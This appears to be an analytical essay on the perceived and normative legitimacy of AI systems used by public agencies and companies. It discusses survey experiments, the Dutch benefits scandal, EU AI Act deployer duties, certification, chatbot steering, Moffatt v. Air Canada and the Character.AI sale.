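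Public agencies also need people's cooperation. A benefits office, for example, depends on people to apply and report changes in their income. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) draws on Tyler's framework for studying courts, in which people are more likely to comply and cooperate with an authority they see as legitimate. In the experiments on one government's failure and another's algorithm, parents who had read about an algorithm's mistakes said they would be less likely to apply for family benefits. Even an accurate system distributes benefits poorly if it discourages eligible families from applying.

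Opposition can also end a project. After widespread criticism during the pandemic, the British government scrapped an algorithm that predicted students' exam grades. Toronto's plan for a "smart city" district, run with a sister company of Google, collapsed after three years of dispute over privacy and surveillance. Stone and Mittelstadt see this pressure as a reason to keep measuring perceived legitimacy, since deployers that need public support may change their behaviour to keep it.

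### Why acceptance does not suffice

People can accept a system because they don't know what is wrong with it. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct became public. Stone and Mittelstadt think people are especially likely to make this mistake with automated decisions, because companies keep the software secret, its output looks objective, and people seldom re-examine institutions they depend on every day.

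Acceptance can also depend on the deployer's reputation. Kenyans were more willing to use a payment portal when they read that Safaricom ran it, and Americans were less opposed to funding police AI when the agency was their local sheriff's office. Both experiments changed only the deployer's name. A deployer could therefore gain acceptance by putting a popular partner's name on a system, without improving the system or obtaining more authority to use it.

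Finally, most of the people who accept a system may never be subject to it. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024) found that welfare claimants were much less willing than others to accept AI in the welfare system. Claimants made up about 20% of its representative American sample, so the overall average mostly reflected the views of non-claimants. Non-claimants also misjudged what claimants wanted, so asking them to imagine being claimants would not have solved the problem.

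The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much harm an average can hide. The authorities used a biased algorithm to detect benefits fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. A court in The Hague has since held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026). The number of victims is uncertain. The newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

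A tax authority has a much better claim than a private company to check who is entitled to public money. The scandal was mainly a failure of procedure and results, which the authority's legal powers did not excuse. An opinion poll might well have missed the problem. If 1% of adults had been wrongly accused and all of them disapproved, while 70% of everyone else approved, overall approval would still have been about 69%. Officials also had a ready reason to discount complaints from people they had labelled as fraudsters.

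When someone affected by a system says the agency has the facts wrong, that objection is evidence about the system, while a stranger's approval is not. This doesn't mean that the people affected should have a veto, since someone committing fraud will also object to fraud detection, and taxpayers and honest claimants have a stake in it too.

### Trust and control when government delegates to AI

People can also become more trusting of a government that uses AI while feeling that they have less control over it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, predicted this kind of tension from principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent who often knows more about it, and then struggles to check that the agent is doing the task as intended. Here citizens are the ultimate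 principal, and the government, which acts for them, delegates in turn to an AI system. The AI has no selfish motives, but biased data or a badly chosen objective can produce decisions that nobody wanted.

Wuttke and colleagues identify three problems with this delegation:

- Assessability is whether the principal can tell how the AI reaches its decisions. An agency can't correct a bias that it can't see.
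- Dependency is whether the principal could take the task back. An agency that dismisses its tax inspectors may soon have nobody able to do their work.
- Contestability is whether people can challenge a decision and have it changed. A right to appeal is worth little if the staff who hear appeals just approve whatever the AI recommends.

The researchers call the likely result "failure by success". When an AI system works well, the agency has an incentive to use it more and employ fewer people, which makes the agency less able to notice or repair later failures.

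An experiment tested how the public would react, using answers from 1,198 British adults. Each participant read one description of tax administration, one of welfare applications and one of risk assessment for bail, which gave 3,594 judgments. Each description was randomly chosen from five versions. In one, officials did the work. In another, AI did it with clear benefits. Each of the other three described the same benefits and then one of the three problems. Participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on seven-point scales.

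| Who does the work | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | about 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and poor contestability | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and poor assessability | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Describing only the benefits raised trust by half a point (95% interval 0.40 to 0.62) but also made people feel less in control. When the description added any of the three problems, trust fell below the level for officials, and 66% to 71% of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

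The gain in trust may have little to do with AI. The officials in the comparison were slow and made mistakes, while the AI was fast and cheap. One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions". A description of fast, careful officials might have raised trust just as much.

The texts about problems were also strongly worded. The tax version on contestability described "an anonymous machine" making the important decisions and a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". One of the questions about control was then whether "anonymous forces" made decisions that affect the participant's life. The large effects therefore show how people react to a vivid account of badly run AI, and a balanced account of the same risks would probably have had smaller effects. The smaller loss of control in the benefits-only version is more informative, because that text contained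 no criticism of the AI.

The participants who lost trust had a reasonable basis for doing so. If an agency really can't explain its decisions, reverse them or do without its supplier, it has a weaker claim to make them. Perceived legitimacy fell because participants learned of problems that also affect normative legitimacy. A survey taken when an agency first introduces AI would not detect this drop, because the savings are obvious and the staff are still there.

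### How information and experience change people's views

If reading about risks changes opinions this much, it matters how well informed people were to begin with. In early 2023, researchers ran a field experiment with American workers on Mechanical Turk, 1,502 of whom completed the final survey. The workers thought they were doing ordinary paid tasks. Some learned that an algorithm had assigned their task and others that a staff member had, and only some got the better-paid task that most wanted. In fact, they all did the same work, classifying eight expert comments. Depending on the group, these were mostly about the benefits of AI, mostly about its risks, or about fashion.

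Several days later, the workers answered a seemingly unrelated survey about using algorithms in public policy. Being assigned a task by an algorithm had no detectable effect on their views, even if it had denied them the better-paid task. But workers assigned by the algorithm had been less satisfied and had put in less effort.

Reading about AI changed opinions. Workers who read about AI's benefits were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using algorithms to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Those who read about AI's risks were 8 points less likely to. Even initial sceptics became more favourable after reading about the benefits. Opinions on using algorithms for parole and other decisions about punishing individuals hardly changed.

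A few minutes of relevant reading might change uninformed approval or opposition, so both deserve limited weight. But people's willingness to learn is also a reason to consult them properly. Each group that read about AI saw seven comments on one side and one on the other, and its views moved toward the side with seven. A deployer that controls what people read could produce acceptance in the same way, so a fair consultation also needs information from the deployer's critics.

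Experience had no effect in the experiment, which suggests that a public agency shouldn't treat years of use without complaint as an endorsement. People may not connect their own dealings with an algorithm to the question of whether governments should use one. But the algorithm belonged to a private employer, and only a couple of dollars were at stake. Losing a benefit to a government algorithm could well have more effect.

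Information about harm also affects some people more than others. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) asked 4,378 American parents about a school district that could not afford tutors for every child who needed one. When the parents compared an algorithm with a lottery, a simple rule, requests from parents or a counsellor's judgment, 63% thought the algorithm was fairer. After they read that it had overlooked children who moved between districts, many of them from poorer families, only 43% thought the district should use it.

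Some of this drop may come from the change in question, since parents first said which method was fairer and later which one the district should use. They also read about faults in the algorithm but not in the alternatives. Neither explains the differences between parents as easily. Among those who had first favoured the algorithm, about 44% of parents with a high-school education or less turned against it, compared with 34% of those with a college degree. Parents with incomes below $30,000 were also more likely to turn against it than those with incomes above $100,000. The parents most willing to keep the algorithm were those whose children were least likely to lose out.

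### Does using AI change trust in the institution?

The experiments on delegation described what the AI did, but Collins and Jones showed that merely mentioning AI can change how much people trust an institution. Between July 2020 and April 2021, they asked separate samples of Americans how much they trusted the people in charge of an institution "to do what is best for society". Some questions specified that the institution used AI.

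| Institution | Trust with no mention of AI (1 to 7) | Trust if it uses AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.19 |

Government agencies gained but remained the least trusted of the four. Collins and Jones suggest that they gained because Americans trusted the government even less than they trusted AI. This explanation fits the idea that people who distrust officials may prefer a machine, though the question was about the people in charge, not the AI.

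Telling people that companies trained their workers to recognise implicit bias lowered trust by 0.46 points, slightly more than telling them that companies used AI. The same statement about the police lowered trust by 0.51 points. The losses are therefore not all specific to AI, and people may be reacting partly to any tool they associate with public controversy. The answers predate ChatGPT, so the figures may be different now.

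These findings are a problem for the view that legitimacy depends only on what people believe. None of the questions mentioned a change in the institution's legal powers, procedures or results. On that view, a few words in a survey would have made the police less legitimate and government agencies more so.

### Institutions that vouch for AI

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that people can reasonably trust AI without judging each system themselves, if they know that experts inspect it and can punish those who misuse it. People often don't know when AI is affecting them, and they couldn't assess every system even if they did. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Knowles says that the public are "incapable of determining the trustworthiness of individual AIs" and that doing so is not their responsibility.

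The institution Knowles and Richards have in mind is the wider system of rules, auditors and regulators that governs developers and deployers, not the deployer itself. They argue that people will trust this system only if an agreed account of what counts as trustworthy AI, norms reinforced by visible penalties, and someone with the power to enforce them all work together. Developers would document their systems for expert auditors, whose past decisions would guide later ones, much as in case law. People trust a doctor they have never met because they believe someone checks who may practise, and they would then trust AI for roughly the same reason.

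The theory explains why a hospital's own assurances might not be enough, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a survey in Portugal in which openness and firm regulation mattered most for people's trust in public agencies' AI. It also describes an online experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues, in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on participants' trust or support. Participants' existing trust in government and worries about privacy were better predictors of both.

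The Belgian result is not decisive against Knowles and Richards, who complain that statements of ethical principles rarely come with enforcement. Telling people that a regulator had shut down a harmful system would be a fairer test. But the result suggests that it is hard to reassure people who already distrust the government. They may also distrust a government regulator, particularly one meant to supervise another part of the same state. After the childcare benefits scandal, a Dutch parent would have good reason to ask why the existing checks had not protected her.

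Knowles and Richards also suggest that explaining to the public how an AI works could erode trust, by implying that people have to check it themselves. This is doubtful, since Americans were more willing to accept government algorithms that came with an explanation of the decision. However, knowing why they lost a benefit is more useful to people than knowing how the model works, and Knowles and Richards do want people to be able to challenge AI in court.

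Relying on regulators also requires people to calibrate their trust in the regulators. People who can't judge a hospital's chatbot may be no better at judging whether its auditor is competent or independent. A reputable auditor with weak methods would give them the same false confidence as a reputable hospital with a poor chatbot. Published penalties and withdrawn systems would give people some evidence, but a regulator that reports few failures may be supervising excellent systems or missing bad ones.

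A competent auditor can answer some questions about legitimacy, such as whether a welfare agency's algorithm is accurate and whether claimants can appeal, but it can't give the agency the right to score claimants in the first place. On Stone and Mittelstadt's account, that right has to come from a process in which the claimants have as much say as anyone else.

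## What should oversight do if people judge an AI by its deployer?

Even when an organisation is entitled to use an AI system, its name may lead people to rely on the system too much or too little. Regulators can't do much about what people think of hospitals or insurers, but they can influence what else people learn about a system and who pays when it goes wrong. What regulators should do depends on how the deployer's name misleads people. People may not know who runs the system, the deployer's reputation may make the system seem better or worse than it is, or the deployer may profit from the advice.

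### Naming the organisations behind a system

A patient who doesn't know that a contractor built her hospital's chatbot won't think to ask whether the hospital checks the contractor's work. A short notice could tell her, for instance, that St Anne's Hospital runs the chatbot, that a company called Brightwell built it on another company's language model, and that Brightwell needs the hospital's approval to change the chatbot's instructions. Patients are least likely to guess the part about instructions, yet whoever writes them can quickly change the chatbot's recommendations without changing the model.

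Names alone may not change how closely people follow advice. Calling a chatbot Chinese instead of American made no detectable difference to its influence. A notice also gives people more names to judge by, so a patient who admires the model's developer might trust the chatbot more, even if the developer never tested it on patients. A better reason to name the organisations is to show people where to complain and let doctors and journalists question the right one, even if most patients ignore the notice. A notice can identify who controls the chatbot's instructions without publishing the instructions themselves, which companies may consider trade secrets.

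The EU's AI Act does not require a notice like this for ordinary chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the purpose as helping people make informed decisions and calibrate their trust. But a patient can know that a chatbot is an AI and still not know who runs it, and nearly everyone in the British persuasion experiment knew without a label that they were talking to an AI.

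The duty also applies to organisations that put their own brand on a chatbot, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), so a hospital can't leave it entirely to its contractor. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement, but in July 2026 most member states weren't on track to appoint them by the August deadline.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template public bodies use to publish records of their algorithmic tools, comes closer to the notice for St Anne's. Since 2024, government policy, though not statute, has required central departments and some of their agencies to complete it for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with people directly. A full record names the organisation and team responsible and any outside supplier, and describes human review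 and how people can appeal. The scheme does not cover private companies. The records are on a government website rather than in the chat window, so they are more useful to researchers than to someone asking about a benefit.

### The AI Act's duties on deployers

Most of the AI Act's duties on deployers cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing or deciding who gets essential services. A chatbot that only gives a hospital's opening hours would probably not count as high-risk. The amending law of July 2026 postponed many of these duties because, according to the European Union, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies needed to supervise and assess AI systems. The dates below come from the amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces.

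| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Register high-risk systems, and public bodies' use of them (Article 49) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Oversee and monitor high-risk systems, and tell people affected (Article 26) | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | 2 December 2027 |

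Under Article 49, a public authority must register itself and its use of a high-risk system in an EU database. The public will be able to see most of the database, but not the entries from police and migration authorities. The July amendment did not change when this duty starts, but Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027. The amendment also postponed the article that defines high-risk systems, so an organisation could argue that it has nothing to register yet.

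Even a complete database would reveal much less about private deployers. An insurer's supplier has to register its system, but the insurer does not have to register that it uses the system, so a customer may not find out from the database whether her insurer uses it.

The new duties may not apply to older systems for years. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but an insurer that keeps using an unchanged system has no such deadline.

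Supervision depends on who built the system as well as who uses it. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It supervises a deployer of such a system only if the deployer belongs to the same company as the provider. If a hospital uses a model developer's own chatbot, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the hospital. A patient who doesn't know which organisation did what could easily complain to the wrong regulator.

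### Testing each deployment

Patients with no other evidence may trust a poor chatbot because they trust the hospital that deploys it. Independent testers could provide more evidence by publishing results for each deployment rather than for the software in general, since two hospitals may use the same product with different instructions and arrangements for passing emergencies to staff. The tests should also involve ordinary patients, because people using a model can do much worse than the model alone.

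Dangerous errors are hard to measure because they should be rare. If testers find none in n conversations, they can be 95% confident only that

true error rate < about 3 ÷ n

If 400 conversations contain no dangerous errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.75%. If a million people each had one conversation, as many as 7,500 of them could receive dangerous advice. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a dangerous error, and clinicians would have to check every one.

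A small hospital could not afford this testing, which it would have to repeat whenever the developer changed the model. Hospitals might then delay updates that make a chatbot safer. They could reduce the cost by sharing tests of the common software and testing locally only what differs, such as the instructions or the emergency arrangements. It is unclear how many patients would read the results. The results may do more good by influencing which products hospitals buy, since clinicians are better placed to use them.

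Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to collect some of the evidence that testers would need, but not to publish an error rate. Deployers must monitor each system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

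Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. These deployers include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services such as health care or housing, and certain banks and insurers. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and how anyone can complain.

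The Article 27 assessment is mainly a forecast of harm, not a test of how well the system works. The deployer sends the results to the authority but is not required by Article 27 to publish them. In "similar cases", the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. That saves work, but the earlier assessment could miss what makes the new deployment different.

### Certifying a system from a distrusted deployer

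An insurer may offer a better chatbot than a famous hospital does and still struggle to persuade people to use it. Publishing its own test results may not help, because people who distrust the insurer have reason to distrust its results too. An outside body could test the chatbot and publish the results under its own name.

The evidence that inspection by a trusted outside body would make people more willing to rely on an AI is discouraging. Kenyans were not detectably more willing to use a county government's portal when they read that Safaricom was jointly launching it, even though they trusted Safaricom more than the county. But Safaricom was a partner in the project, and nobody told participants that it had inspected the portal. An experiment with a real inspector who could fail the system might turn out differently.

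A certificate's value also depends on how well the certifier distinguishes good systems from bad ones. Suppose half of insurers' chatbots are good. If a certifier passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, about 82% of certified chatbots are good. If it passes 80% of the bad ones instead, only about 53% are, barely more than the 50% among all insurers' chatbots. Companies that can choose their certifier have an incentive to pick a lenient one. A regulator could check for leniency by secretly submitting systems with known faults and publishing how many each certifier passed.

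The AI Act provides for limited outside certification. Providers generally have to document their high-risk systems and declare that the systems meet the rules. Under the July amendment, member states can approve outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and for systems in regulated products. A system for scoring benefit claims will therefore usually have only its provider's declaration. Even an outside assessor would examine the provider's system rather than how a particular benefits office uses it.

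### Disclosing and limiting a deployer's interest

Disclosure is the usual remedy when a deployer profits from its AI's advice, but it isn't enough on its own. Telling people that a chatbot had been instructed to persuade them cut its influence by about half, while labels on sponsored books had an uncertain effect. A pension site should therefore state plainly that it earns commission on fund A and has instructed its chatbot to recommend that fund.

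Some customers will miss even a plain notice, so regulators should also limit steering. They could simply require that commission not change the chatbot's recommendation. To check this, inspectors could ask the chatbot the same set of customers' questions twice, changing only which fund, if any, pays commission. If it recommended fund A to 40% of customers when neither fund paid and to 55% when fund A did, the commission would account for the extra 15 percentage points. Inspectors would also need to compare how the chatbot describes the other funds, because the book-selling chatbots did much of their promotion by criticizing the alternatives.

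Steering is harder to define when the deployer's interests overlap with the user's. A hospital earns money when its chatbot sends patients to its own clinics, but many patients would rather see a doctor who already has their records. If a rule made the chatbot treat every clinic in the city equally, these patients might get worse advice. Advertising also pays for some free chatbots, and strictly limiting it could leave people who can't afford a subscription without a chatbot. A rule against secret payments would be easier to defend than one against every recommendation that earns the deployer money.

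Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require deployers to disclose what they earn from a chatbot's advice. EU consumer law bans undisclosed paid placement in search results, but it is less clear how that ban applies when a chatbot promotes a product by describing it in more favorable words.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Some errors will get past all of these checks, and people then need someone to hold responsible. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where the customer's reliance on the deployer was part of the legal argument. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. When Air Canada refused to refund the difference, Moffatt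 took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless about its accuracy, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statement and that the correct policy was available through the link. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was more accurate than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

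The tribunal ruled this way without establishing who had built the chatbot. That helps customers, who can rarely tell whether the model, the contractor or the airline is at fault. The ruling also gives the deployer a reason to test its chatbot and to negotiate with its suppliers over who pays for errors.

The case is a limited precedent. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, the loss was easy to calculate, and Moffatt had kept a screenshot. A patient whose chatbot dismissed an early symptom would find it much harder to prove what harm the delay had caused. Deployers should at least let users keep a copy of their conversations. However, the threat of lawsuits may make chatbots too cautious to be useful.

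Public officials also answer to voters, and some scholars worry that an official could escape blame by pointing to an algorithm. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this with 2,765 Americans. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In different versions, the judge decided alone, or followed or overruled advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

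People blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm was involved. Compared with a judge who decided alone, blame was higher by about 9% of the scale for a judge who followed the algorithm and by about 6% for one who overruled it. The type of adviser made no detectable difference. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not make them blame the judge any less. In a follow-up with 1,423 people, the differences from a judge who decided alone were smaller and could have been due to chance.

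The follow-up gives some evidence about why. Some participants thought that a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on her own judgment, and they blamed her more. People who trusted experts more also blamed a judge more for overruling the algorithm. Ozer and colleagues could not test the opposite mistake, jailing someone who would have done no harm, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. They also described the algorithm's developers favourably, as computer scientists and criminal justice experts, and did not vary the developers' identity.

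These results are more reassuring about voters than about judges. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, in which a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expected to receive less of the blame if things went wrong after they followed the recommendation. If so, they were acting on a belief about the public that these experiments do not support. Requiring officials to record their own reasons for following or overruling an algorithm would make it harder for them to use it to avoid responsibility.

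People also seem willing to challenge algorithms in court. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), from the research organisation RAND, surveyed Americans about decisions on employment and unemployment. People considered an algorithm less fair, less transparent and more prone to error than a human who made the same decision. They were also slightly more likely to say they would take legal action over the algorithm's decision. Saying so in a survey takes little effort, though, while a real claimant has to find a lawyer and gather evidence.

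She also has to know that an algorithm was involved. From December 2027, deployers must tell people when they use a stand-alone high-risk system in decisions about them. Under a recital to the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the notice should also cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. A good notice would also name a person who can reverse the decision.

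### When the deployer changes

People may keep trusting a deployer that no longer runs the system. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). In November, state officials objected to a sale that included users' conversations (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Character.AI said the service would keep running and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

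A user could therefore open the same app and talk to the same character, but be dealing with a different company. She may have told the chatbot very personal things last year, under the old owner's promises. The new owner could also change the chatbot's instructions, perhaps to sell her things, while she kept trusting it out of habit.

Before a sale transfers their data, users should learn who the buyer is, how it makes money, which of their chats it will receive and whether the old privacy promises still bind it. They should also learn how to delete or download their chats before the transfer, and who will handle complaints about things that happened under the old owner. After the sale, they need to hear about any important change to the model or its instructions. The notice should appear in the chat itself, because an email about a change of ownership is easy to ignore.

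The AI Act partly addresses this problem, but for companies rather than users. When another organisation takes over as provider of a high-risk system, for example by putting its own name on it, the first provider generally has to hand over technical documentation and explain the system's known limitations and failures. These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest, and they don't include informing the system's users. A companion chatbot may not count as high-risk.

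Even a good notice may not be enough. The weak effect of origin labels suggests that many people would keep using a familiar chatbot as before when the organisation behind it changes, though none of the experiments on deployers tested this. The safer default would be to transfer old chats only if the user agrees. This would probably lower the sale price and leave less for creditors, who in a bankruptcy may include people with claims against the company. Some users would also be upset if a companion chatbot lost their history because they missed a message. The old company could reduce that harm by keeping the chats for a few months, without giving the buyer access, while users decide.
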